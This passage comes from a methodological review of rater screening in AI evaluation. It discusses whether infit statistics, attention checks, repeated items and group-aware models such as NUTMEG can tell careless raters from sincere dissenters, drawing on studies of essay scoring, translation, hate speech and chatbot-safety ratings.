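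Prescriptive raters closely resemble Linacre's rating machines. Descriptive raters have more freedom than his independent experts, whom he still asks to judge from the same point of view. A Rasch analyst who excludes raters for having a different point of view is therefore enforcing a standard, even if the instructions asked for opinions.

### A spectrum from noise to signal

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, start from the task instead of the evaluator's purpose. They use a three-part scale from content analysis research to decide when disagreement is noise that obscures the right label and when it is signal that an evaluator should keep.

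| Kind of task | Example | Likely meaning of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest content | Counting how often a name appears in a document | Somebody made a mistake |
| Latent pattern content | Identifying what a picture shows | Somebody made a mistake, or the picture is ambiguous |
| Latent projective content | Deciding whether a remark is sexist | People have different experiences and beliefs |

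For tasks at the top of the table, a rater who keeps disagreeing with the others is probably careless or confused, and excluding that person improves the result. For tasks at the bottom, the same pattern is no reason to exclude anyone. For those in the middle, the evaluator needs to look at the disputed items before deciding. One evaluation can contain all three kinds of task, so it might be right to exclude a rater's word counts but keep their judgements of humour. Bannò and colleagues' rule for essay raters doesn't allow this, because it either keeps or excludes a rater entirely.

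The spectrum and the two paradigms can lead to different advice. Hate speech is at the subjective end of the spectrum, but Röttger and colleagues would let a company write detailed rules and hold raters to them. Kraus and Kroll warn that such rules can produce agreement on something that nobody else recognises. They recount a study of television violence whose carefully trained raters put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Both pieces of advice can be right, because "Does this break our policy?" and "Would our users find this offensive?" are different questions. Raters who ignore the policy get the first question wrong, but having unusual feelings is not an error in answering the second.

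### Can a distribution hide careless work?

An evaluator who keeps every score also keeps scores from people who weren't reading. Suppose 10% of attentive raters find an answer offensive, and one rater in five clicks yes or no at random. The reported share will be about 18%, and the evaluator may mistake the extra eight percentage points for a minority opinion. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction for toxic comments. Giving raters more context or time should reduce disagreement caused by a lack of either, but not disagreement caused by their beliefs.

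Perspectivists can reply that they also exclude people, but for carelessness rather than dissent. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and their nine raters got 95.3% to 100% of them right. When the raters saw 96 comments a second time, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time on average. The researchers therefore excluded nobody, even though one Moroccan rater labeled 33% of comments sexist and another labeled 55%. These checks are good evidence that the raters paid attention, but answers on easy comments don't show whether someone judged the borderline ones with care.

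Disagreement can still influence the choice of raters. Bazaid and Zubiaga tightened their recruitment rules after a pilot in which some participants' labels differed markedly from the others'. Those participants included a foreign national and a person living abroad, so their labels weren't the only reason to think they were outside the intended community. Aroyo and Welty go further and label workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with both the crowd and every other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences to avoid penalising workers for a bad batch. Their rule protects workers who share a minority view, but it would label a careful worker as low quality if no one else shared that worker's view.

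### Choosing one model

A developer may have to choose between two models, and a pair of distributions doesn't settle which is better. Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters meant to stop a company's chatbot from answering controversial questions. The filters agreed little better than chance, with a kappa of .09 on 7,795 questions, and the stricter one flagged 988 that the other let through. The researchers recruited 86 people online to judge whether 50 of those 988 questions called for a subjective or value-based response. They excluded six people for failing an attention check and nobody for disagreeing. Alpha among the remaining 80 was only .21, but most questions had average ratings towards the "yes" end, and Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

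The case shows that a developer can make a decision without first removing dissenters. It is a less convincing example of using distributions, because the researchers averaged the answers to each question, with yes as 1, maybe as 2 and no as 3. An average of 2 could mean everyone said maybe, or half said yes and half said no. The researchers also didn't ask whether the chatbot should refuse the questions, and someone may think a question calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer it.

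Someone must eventually decide how much each opinion counts, even after the distribution is reported. A company with one product for everybody might prefer a model that writes answers like A, which hardly anyone dislikes. A company that knows which users are beginners could give them a model that writes answers like B. Reporting the distribution lets other people see this decision and disagree with it, while excluding raters beforehand hides part of it.

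### Whom do the raters represent?

Most rater pools are not samples of any definite population, even though a distribution of their ratings resembles the result of an opinion poll. Röttger and colleagues think that a representative distribution for each item requires dozens or even hundreds of raters from the population of interest. One study they mention recruited 641 people but covered only 15 examples. Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge that three people aged 20 to 31 can't represent everyone who speaks a dialect. Kraus and Kroll recruited people who resembled the chatbot's users, but they concede that crowdsourcing websites don't yet represent whole countries.

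A majority label or a fair average from the same people has the same weakness, which is harder to notice in a single number. Excluding dissenters can make the pool even less representative if they come mostly from one group. The best remedy is to decide whose opinions matter before recruiting anyone. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of harassment of women journalists that used women journalists as raters. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many raters they used, the raters' expertise and pay, and which data they discarded and why. Without a defined population, an evaluator can report that three of these ten raters found the joke insulting but cannot infer that 30% of users would.

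## Does a high infit value mean an inconsistent rater?

The case for excluding misfitting raters is strongest if a high infit means that a rater is unreliable. Many researchers interpret infit that way. Bannò and colleagues used it to evaluate the "consistency" of their 80 raters. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, a study of a test for managers, advises retraining or replacing raters whose infit is more than two standard deviations from the mean. That rule could not have flagged anyone in the study, which had only five raters, because none of five values can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from their mean.

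People who would keep misfitting raters, or report their disagreement, reply that a rater can be unusual without being inconsistent.

### What Linacre's inference assumes

On the Winsteps website's help page about rater reliability in Facets, Linacre says that intra-rater reliability "can be deduced from the rater's fit statistics". He says that lower infit or outfit means higher reliability, because a reliable rater's scores can be predicted from one another. If he is right, an evaluator can measure intra-rater consistency without asking anyone to score an output twice.

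Inferring inconsistency from a high infit value assumes that all raters are judging the same single quality. The model estimates that quality from the whole pool's scores, so a reliable rater's scores will not match its predictions if that rater is judging something else.

*Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* calls this assumption homogeneity and illustrates it with everyday tasks. Most people find it easier to use a remote control than to wash their back and neck. People with poor fine motor control may find the remote control harder, so their answers misfit the model, even though they might give the same answers every day.

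Rater C from the earlier invented example had an infit of 3.11. Suppose C rates the same five answers a week later and gives identical scores, while rater B, whose infit was 0.95, changes every score.

| Rater | First scores | Scores a week later | Scores repeated | Infit each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.95 |
| C | 4, 2, 5, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 5, 2, 3 | 5 of 5 | 3.11 |

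B's new scores are as far from the expected ratings as the old ones, but on the other side, so B's infit stays the same. The example is extreme, but it shows that a rater can do well on one of infit and intra-rater consistency and badly on the other.

A little algebra explains why. Imagine that a rater could score the same output many times without remembering the earlier scores. Let $m$ be the average of those scores and $v$ their variance. With $E$ for the expected rating and $W$ for the variance the model predicts, the rater's infit would on average be:

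$$\text{infit}\approx\frac{\sum (m-E)^2}{\sum W}+\frac{\sum v}{\sum W}$$

The first part comes from the rater's stable differences from the pool, and the second comes from inconsistency. C's infit consists entirely of the first part. Linacre's inference holds when the first part is zero, which is equivalent to assuming a single shared quality.

Even without the assumption, a rater with a very low infit over many outputs can't be very inconsistent, because neither part of the formula can be negative. But a high infit doesn't guarantee that a rater is inconsistent.

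Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured stable disagreement and inconsistency separately. Twelve AI models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times. After adjustment for essay quality and model severity, the models' stable disagreements about particular essays had a variance of 3,471. The variance between a model's repeated scores for the same essay was 1,877. An analyst with only one score per essay from each model could not have separated the two, and about 65% of the apparent noise would have been stable disagreement that recurred in the next round.

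Human raters probably vary more from one occasion to the next than the AI models do, so the proportion may not apply to them. The AI models were also consistent without being accurate. Nine of the twelve reached the usual standard of reliability with one scoring and the other three with two, but their scores correlated with the human scores at only .47 to .56.

### The rater who never varies

Treating high consistency as proof of quality is the opposite mistake. A rater who gives every output the same score is perfectly consistent but provides no information about which outputs are better. Linacre compares this to the attenuation paradox, which *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces to work on test theory in the 1940s and 1950s.

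Paradoxically, making a test more reliable can eventually make it less valid. Reliability rises as the questions become more alike, but Linacre (1996) explains in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* that questions that all correlate perfectly act as a single question. A spelling test that asked for the same word 20 times would be very reliable, but it would only show whether someone could spell that word.

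The attenuation paradox may be uncommon in ordinary tests. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, found that it persists with a more suitable measure of validity, but over a smaller range of cases. He also warned against exaggerating how often it occurs. A rater who hardly varies is easier to imagine, especially if an evaluator penalizes disagreement.

Infit is not necessarily very low for a rater who gives every answer the same rating, because it depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose someone gives a 3 to all five answers in the example. The expected ratings run from 2 to 4, the squared residuals add up to 2.5, and infit is 0.68, which is within the usual range of 0.5 to 1.5. If the expected ratings were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with the same variances, the squared residuals would add up to 10 and infit would be 2.70, which would make the rater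 look erratic even though they still gave every answer a 3.

### Infit and centrality

Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, tested how well infit detects a milder form of this behaviour, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. They simulated 25 raters with known levels of centrality, from a strong preference for the middle categories to a strong preference for the extremes. Two raters scored each examinee on a five-category scale, and the researchers repeated each simulation 100 times.

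In the first study, the scoring criteria were similar in difficulty, and infit tracked centrality fairly well. More central raters had lower infits, as the usual interpretation predicts, and the average correlations between infit and centrality were between −.81 and −.90. The correlations were stronger with 1,000 examinees than with 500.

In the second study, Jin and Eckes used 1,000 examinees and four criteria, two easy and two hard, and widened the gap between them.

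| Difficulty of the easy and hard criteria (logits) | Correlation between infit and centrality | Average infit of the most central rater |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −.71 | 0.90 |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | −.04 | 1.17 |
| −2 and 2 | .60 | 1.45 |

The relationship reversed with the widest gap. About 30% of the most central rater's infit values were above 1.5, so an evaluator using that limit would have excluded this rater in some simulations and kept them in others, although the rater's habits never changed. Raters who favoured the extremes had average infits below 1.

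The reason is the same as for the rater who gave only 3s. When one criterion is easy and another is hard, the model predicts high scores on the first and low scores on the second. A rater who gives middling scores on both will be too low on the first and too high on the second to match those predictions. This could easily happen in evaluations of AI outputs if nearly every answer is grammatical and hardly any is original. A cautious rater who gives middling scores on both criteria may then look noisy.

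Other statistics tracked centrality much better. Central raters score weak work higher than expected and strong work lower, so the correlation between their residuals and the expected ratings is negative. This statistic had a correlation of −.98 with true centrality, however far apart the criteria were. Even the standard deviation of a rater's raw scores, which needs no model, had a correlation of −.93 to −.96 with true centrality.

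Jin and Eckes then examined a German speaking exam in which pairs drawn from 31 raters had scored 1,347 examinees. The raters used a four-category scale for some tasks and a three-category scale for others, so the researchers could compare each rater's results on the two scales.

| Statistic | Correlation between a rater's values on the two scales |
|---|---|
| Infit | .09 |
| Correlation of residuals with expected ratings | .36 |
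| Spread of the rater's thresholds | .57 |
| Standard deviation of raw scores | .76 |

Nobody knew the raters' true centrality, so we can't tell from these figures which statistic was right. But if infit measured a lasting trait such as carelessness, raters with high values on one scale should have tended to have high values on the other, and in this exam they hardly did. Jin and Eckes conclude that infit is unsuitable for identifying central raters.

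### How the model and the pool affect infit

A rater's infit can also change when the analyst sets up the model differently. In *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, Adams and Wu (2010) analysed scores for 8,296 pieces of writing by sixth-year students. Two raters, chosen at random from 16, scored each piece for overall performance and for textual features such as spelling and sentence structure.

All 16 raters looked noisy, with infits from 1.09 to 1.86. Chance alone would usually produce values between about 0.91 and 1.09. When Adams and Wu dropped the scores for textual features and fitted the model again, the infits fell to between 0.88 and 1.48.

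The raters gave a piece the same score on both criteria more often than the model predicted. The model treated the two scores as separate evidence when they were largely the same judgement given twice. Adams and Wu concluded that this redundancy caused the apparent noise. An evaluator using an upper limit of 1.5 would have excluded two raters in the first analysis and none in the second. Evaluators who ask for separate scores on criteria such as clarity and coherence may create the same problem.

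Researchers also use simulations to test whether missing scores make faulty raters harder to find. According to Jin and Eckes, Wind and Jones simulated several designs in which raters scored only some of the work, and central raters' average infit was between 0.35 and 0.48 in every design. Jin and Eckes also describe a simulation in which Stafford and colleagues could still identify severe and central raters when only 5% of examinees had a second rater, though this simulation used severity estimates and thresholds rather than infit.

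These results suggest that detection is still possible with sparse data as long as the raters remain connected, but they do not show that a fixed infit cut-off works across designs. Wind and Jones's central raters had average infits below 0.5, while Jin and Eckes's most central rater often had an infit above 1. All the simulated raters also judged the same underlying quality, so the results can't show how often an evaluator would wrongly exclude someone with a different standard. Aubin, St-Onge and Renaud (2018), in *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic*, likewise note that there is little evidence on how well some statistics detect biased raters.

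A pool with many poor raters causes a more basic problem, because their scores help to set the predictions. Suppose careless raters' squared residuals are three times as large as careful raters', and the model's predicted variance equals the average for the whole pool. A rough calculation gives these infits:

| Share of careless raters | Infit of careless raters | Infit of careful raters |
|---|---|---|
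| 10% | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.15 | 0.38 |

In the last row, a range of 0.5 to 1.5 would keep all the careless raters and exclude all the careful ones. The calculation favors infit because it assumes that the estimates of quality stay accurate, when in practice careless scores would distort them too. Removing the noisiest raters and refitting the model works when they are a minority, but in this pool no rater would be above the upper limit.

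### Comparing fit with accuracy

To test whether misfitting raters are inaccurate, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the same raters. Wind (2012) used scores from a committee of six to eight experts in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*. Twenty trained raters had scored the same 365 essays by eighth-grade students in Georgia on four qualities, each from 1 to 4. Wind counted a rating as accurate only if it matched the committee's exactly, then estimated each rater's accuracy with a Rasch model.

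Accuracy correlated −.743 with outfit but only .181 with infit, and the infit correlation was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, raters with high outfit were less accurate, while infit was not a useful indicator of inaccuracy.

There are reasons to doubt such a sharp contrast. Infit and outfit are usually close when raters have given many ratings. In Adams and Wu's first analysis, the two statistics never differed by more than 0.05. Wind's raters gave 1,460 ratings each, yet their infits and outfits correlated at −.364, and the rater with the highest infit, 1.29, had the lowest outfit, 0.75.

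Wind's tables also conflict with each other. Matching the raters by number and recalculating gives a correlation between accuracy and outfit of about −.34 instead of −.743. Some values may be listed beside the wrong raters. Until someone rechecks the original data, the study is weak evidence that outfit detects inaccuracy or that infit does not.

Wind also reports a correlation of .939 between how often raters gave the same score as other raters and how often their accuracy results matched. This is weaker support for using agreement as a substitute for accuracy than it seems. The two figures are bound to be related, because two raters who give an essay the same score must both match the committee's score or both differ from it. The second figure also measures how often raters were right or wrong together, not how often they were right.

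The choice of cut-off would have mattered more than any of these correlations. Every infit value was between 0.78 and 1.29, so the usual range would have excluded nobody, but a cut-off of ±2 on the standardised values would have excluded 12 of the 20 raters. Seven of those 12 were more predictable than expected.

### Checks to read beside infit

Several kinds of rater can have a high infit, so an evaluator needs other statistics to tell them apart. The table shows what usually happens when most raters in the pool are careful and share a standard.

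| Type of rater | Infit | Correlation with the other raters | Pattern in the residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at random | High | Near zero | None shared with other raters |
| Shares a minority standard | High | Low or negative | Similar to others with that standard |
| Keeps to the middle | Low or high | Often high | Positive for weak outputs, negative for strong ones |
| Severe but otherwise typical | Near 1 | High | None |

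Outfit is the easiest statistic to add, since programs report it alongside infit. If outfit is much higher than infit, the evaluator can look directly at the rater's surprising scores on clear cases.

A rater's correlation with the others shows whether their scores rise and fall with the pool's, while infit also depends on how far each score is from the model's prediction. In *Expert judgement of collaborative cloud classroom quality and its criteria*, two of five experts had infits of 1.45 and 0.84, but the correlation between their scores and the model's estimates was .64 for both. An evaluator who looked only at infit might have questioned only the first expert. Careful raters can also have low correlations, because even good raters will order outputs differently when the outputs are almost equally good.

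Observed agreement is more useful when the analyst compares it with the agreement the model expects. The Winsteps page suggests a version of kappa that does this, with both figures as percentages:

$$\text{Rasch-kappa}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{100-\text{expected}}$$

A Rasch-kappa near zero means that raters match about as often as independent experts should. Two readers in the page's sample report had infits of 1.2 and 0.5. The first matched other readers 28.2% of the time against an expected 20.9%, and the second 30.8% against 21.6%, which gives Rasch-kappas of .09 and .12. The second reader matched the others only slightly more often, so that reader's much lower infit is probably due to smaller misses.

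Agreement between particular pairs of raters can reveal a shared standard. When Linacre removed Brahe from his three scientists and kept the original estimates, the other two, Avogadro and Cavendish, agreed twice as often as expected.

Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, argues that ratings that contradict the accumulated evidence should be investigated but not automatically rejected. This is more cautious than excluding every rater outside a fixed range, and the range evaluators most often use is Linacre's.

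Shared patterns in the residuals can show what to investigate. If three raters all score long answers lower than expected, their residuals will rise and fall together, whereas those of three people clicking at random will not. Analysts can search for such groups with principal component analysis, which finds the strongest shared patterns in a set of numbers. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, a study of examiners in a clinical exam, used this method to check whether the scores reflected more than one underlying quality.

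Some patterns also arise by chance. For its survey questions, *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development* compared the strongest pattern with a rule of thumb and with the patterns expected if the fitted model were true, and treated neither comparison as decisive. An evaluator could use the same approach to look for groups of raters if the raters had scored enough of the same outputs.

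An evaluator who already suspects a reason for the misfit can more simply add a term for it to the statistical model. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for the group that a hateful comment attacked. All nine AI models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' overall severity predicted. An analyst could easily have mistaken this consistent tendency for noise.

Patterns in residuals, like infit, depend on which raters are in the pool. Sunkavalli measured the halo effect in two trained essay raters by correlating their residuals for different qualities of the same essay. On one set of essays, the correlations were between .00 and .07 when the analysis included only the two humans. When Sunkavalli added AI models to the analysis, the humans' correlations rose to .36 and .47, although their scores were the same.

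None of these checks can show whether rater C is inconsistent if nobody else in the pool shares C's standard. C's scores may barely correlate with the others', and C's residuals may resemble no one else's, but random clicking would produce the same results. To distinguish an unusual standard from random clicking, the evaluator needs to have C score the same answers again.

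## Can careless raters be told from dissenting ones?

Having rater C score the same answers again would show whether C's scores are stable, but someone who gives every answer a 3 also has stable scores. The evaluator also needs evidence that C is reading the answers. Comparing C's scores with the majority's can't provide that evidence, because a careful dissenter would also disagree with the majority.

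### Repeated and damaged translations

Machine translation researchers have developed a test for this. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, collected ratings through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where some workers rate carefully and others click through as fast as they can. A common way to screen workers was to check how well they agreed with experts. Graham and colleagues objected that experts disagree among themselves, so a reliable worker may fail. Screening by agreement also automatically raises agreement.

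Their alternative compares each worker only with themselves. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate the fluency of 100 sentences. Ten sentences came up twice, and another ten came up in both a normal version and one the researchers had damaged by copying two of its words into random places. The sentences in each pair were 40 to 60 ratings apart, and workers couldn't go back.

A careful worker should score a repeated sentence similarly each time and a damaged sentence lower than the original. Workers passed if damage lowered their scores by significantly more than their scores changed between repeats. Someone who clicks at random usually fails because damage doesn't consistently lower their scores, and someone who never moves the slider fails because their scores never change. A severe worker can pass, and so can a worker with unusual taste who still marks sentences down for stray words.

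Only 13.1% of workers passed. The rest were not necessarily careless, since 35.7% passed under a different significance test of the same ratings. Even a careful worker needs to rate many pairs to have a good chance of passing. Suppose a careful worker scores damaged sentences 10 points lower on average, and both kinds of difference have a standard deviation of 15 points. This worker would pass about 40% of the time with 10 pairs of each kind, and about 90% of the time with 40 of each.

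Among the workers who passed, the average gap between the same worker's two scores for a sentence was 9.5 points, 4.5 less than among all workers. The test selects for small gaps, so some of this improvement was inevitable. Different workers' scores for the same sentence were also closer together among those who passed, which is more telling because the test did not compare workers with each other.

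Translation researchers kept using the method. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), 131 workers gave 13,214 ratings, half of which came from workers who passed. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) passed 42 of 225 workers who read the translations and 48 of 242 who listened to them. Yet in both groups, the workers who passed ranked a human translation last, below all the machine translations. They were judging each translation against a reference translation, and Ul Haq and colleagues think such workers tend to favour literal wording. Passing the screening showed that the workers were paying attention, but not that they could recognise a good translation.

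Professional translators have largely replaced crowd workers in evaluating machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that crowd ratings correlated poorly with professionals' ratings and ranked the translation systems quite differently. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, WMT, the annual machine translation conference, now gives priority to professionals. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) describes a method used in the conference's 2025 evaluation, Error Span Annotation, which the organisers typically applied to 18 systems per language pair. Raters mark each error, classify it as major or minor, and then give an overall score. The marked errors make an unusual score easier to interpret, because the evaluator can see which words the rater objected to.

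Some researchers also collect second opinions. For one test set in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two professionals independently marked the errors in every text. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translators reviewed errors that they or a colleague had already marked.

### Attention checks and response times

Evaluators of AI outputs more often use attention checks. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI models favour their own answers when acting as raters, removed any human rater who repeatedly failed such checks and had others redo the work. It also compared the raters' scores on 210 outputs with those of a more expert team, and the scores matched 91% of the time on average. This comparison measures agreement, so it could count against a careful dissenter.

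An attention check can also exclude dissenting raters if its answer is less obvious than the evaluator thinks. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) asked people whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers had planned to use 12 items as quality checks because earlier raters had all given them the same label, but the new raters gave even these items varied labels. Excluding everyone who chose a different label from the earlier raters would have removed people with a defensible reading of the sentences.

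Damaged outputs are safer in this respect because the evaluator knows what is wrong with them. For chatbot answers, the evaluator could swap in an answer to a different question. Repeating a few words might not work as well, since a rater who cares only about factual accuracy could reasonably ignore the repetition.

Response times are easy to collect, but speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Graham and colleagues found a few workers who were both very fast and very inaccurate, and refused to pay them. But in Uto and Ueno's experiment, the three students who had only 15 seconds per essay did not look unreliable, and *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found no relationship between how fast people labelled tweets and how well they agreed.

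In that study, agreement depended more on whether people labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was .98 when all the labels came within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower when the first and last were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that academic pressure led people to spread out their later work. Near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that people were working side by side, so it isn't clear that the simultaneous labels were better.

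Workers can also use AI models, which may pass many of these checks. Shvets cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for a writing task, and proposes treating unusually stable labels as a warning sign. When AI models labelled the Sumerian myths repeatedly, their kappa with their own earlier labels was .50 to .85, far above the human expert's. But the models repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited weeks or months, and there was only one expert. Excluding raters for being too consistent might remove the most careful ones.

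### How often raters disagree with themselves

Repeated items are more informative when the second rating comes long after the first. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked German speakers fluent in English to label 96 short texts, half in English and half in German, as hateful or not. Two to eight weeks later, the same people labelled the texts again, with half of them carefully translated into the other language. The researchers expected people to change their labels more often when the language changed, because swearwords seem weaker in a second language.

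Of the 28 people who completed both rounds, 22 answered all eight attention checks correctly. The table shows how often these 22 gave matching labels.

| Comparison | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two different raters | 64.2% | .29 |
| One rater at two times, all texts | 74.5% | .49 |
| One rater at two times, same language | 72.3% | .44 |
| One rater at two times, different language | 76.9% | .53 |

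Changing the language did not make people less consistent. More important for exclusion, they contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the texts.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between raters came from inconsistency. Suppose that on any one occasion, raters $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of calling a text hateful. The chance that they disagree is:

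$$p_i(1-p_j)+p_j(1-p_i)=\big[p_i(1-p_i)+p_j(1-p_j)\big]+(p_i-p_j)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the average chance that the two raters would contradict themselves if they rated again, and the last term is the stable difference between them. Different raters disagreed 35.8% of the time and individual raters contradicted themselves 25.5% of the time, so inconsistency accounts for about 71% of the disagreement and stable differences for about 29%. Among Sunkavalli's AI essay raters, however, stable differences made up most of the apparent noise.

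This estimate treats every change of label as noise, but some may have been real changes of mind, which Zhang and colleagues list among the reasons people disagree with their own earlier ratings. Individuals also tended to change their labels on the texts that divided the raters, with a correlation of .62. A rater may therefore look careless after receiving a batch of difficult texts.

The most consistent rater repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20.0%. Clicking at random between two options would usually give about 50%, so the least consistent rater seems to have done something more systematic. They may have confused the two options in one round, or called nearly everything hateful in one round and hardly anything in the other. Yet they had passed every attention check. Abercrombie and colleagues also report that agreement was similar when they included the people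 who had failed a check.

Preferences between chatbot answers can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about the participant. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
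|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These people were the intended users of the answers, so there was no majority for them to dissent from, yet nearly a third of their preferences changed when they rated again. Some may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. To handle this instability, the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences, which discards uncertain judgements without excluding any raters.

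Raters were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where none of the eight changed a score for meaning, form or overall similarity by more than one point. Different raters were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons, depending on the scale. Even allowing for the chance that raters remembered their earlier scores, the larger disagreements look like differences between people.

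Combining a rater's consistency and agreement into a single reliability score hides the pattern of high consistency and low agreement that would identify a dissenter. The software described in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines them this way and lets the user choose the weights. With equal weights, a steady dissenter who scores .90 for consistency and .20 for agreement gets .55, and so does an ordinary rater who scores .60 and .50.

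### Disagreement in rated chatbot conversations

If disagreement varies with raters' backgrounds, carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the part it describes most fully, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers recruited people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups to compare the groups' ratings.

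Before making these comparisons, they screened for raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The median time per conversation was about two minutes, and for each rater they counted the conversations that took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that. They then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand and removed 19 people, leaving 104.

None of these criteria depends on agreement with the majority, but the published counts from before and after the screening show that it affected some groups more than others.

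| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

The gap in exclusion rates between men and women is a little larger than chance would usually produce. The men may have been less careful. But screening raised the share of women in the pool from half to 55%, so if men and women judge safety differently, it slightly changed the overall result as well as the quality of the ratings.

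Among the remaining raters, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other ethnic groups did, by a standard reliability measure. By two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. These results show that some groups agreed more among themselves than others did, but they don't show that the groups hold different views.

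Other studies compare views more directly. Aroyo and colleagues cite one in which African American and LGBTQ raters differed significantly from others in how toxic they found comments. Zhang and colleagues cite another, with raters from 50 countries, in which nationality affected how hateful people found the same comments. But in some data sets, background explains little of the variation.

Experts also labelled the DICES conversations for safety, and their labels conflicted with the crowd's majority label 34% of the time. In nearly all of these conflicts, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd's majority said "safe". A crowd worker who often dissented by saying "unsafe" might therefore have agreed with the experts more often than the majority did.

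Such a worker might also have been careless. Raters answered 16 detailed questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". Someone who wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would mark about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe and look unusually cautious. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

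### How NUTMEG uses raters' backgrounds

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, offer a statistical model for this problem. It builds on an earlier model called MACE, which estimates the correct label for each item and each rater's competence at the same time. MACE assumes that every item has one correct label, so it interprets persistent dissent as incompetence. NUTMEG instead allows each group of raters to have its own correct label. It works as follows:

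1. The analyst assigns each rater to a group, such as an age group.
2. The model assumes that every item has one true label for each group, which may or may not be the same across groups.
3. Each rater $j$ has a competence $\theta_j$, the probability of giving the group's true label on purpose. The rest of the time, the rater picks labels according to a personal habit that has nothing to do with the item.
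4. The program looks for the competences, habits and group labels that best explain all the ratings together.

If $\xi_j$ is the chance that a rater who isn't trying picks the group's label anyway, the total probability of giving that label is:

$$\theta_j+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j$$

Suppose three raters from group X call a joke harmless and two from group Y call it insulting. All five have a competence of .8, meaning that they recognize the true label 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the two labels at random, so each gives the true label 90% of the time. A model with one true label would assign a 90% probability to the joke being harmless, and would lower its estimate of both Y raters' competence. NUTMEG would assign a probability of almost 100% to the joke being harmless to X and about 99% to it being insulting to Y.

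The model gives less weight to a careless rater's label. A rater with a competence of .8 is nine times as likely to give the true label as the other one, while a rater with a competence of .2 is only 1.5 times as likely. The model can therefore discount careless raters within group Y without discounting the opinion that Y shares.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on artificial data, in which they knew who was careless. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters ignored the item. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence correlated with the true values at .81 on average, compared with .58 for MACE's. When the groups often disagreed, NUTMEG also recovered the minority's opinions much better than the older models did, with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

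Small groups remain a problem. With five raters per item and a minority that makes up 20% of the pool, about a third of items have no minority rater, and the model has to predict the minority's label from similar items. When Ivey and colleagues made the minority 30% of the pool, five labels per item were enough to predict its opinions with 92% accuracy, but with a 10% minority even 15 labels were too few. The model also overestimated disagreement between groups that hardly disagreed, so an evaluator might report a group difference that doesn't exist.

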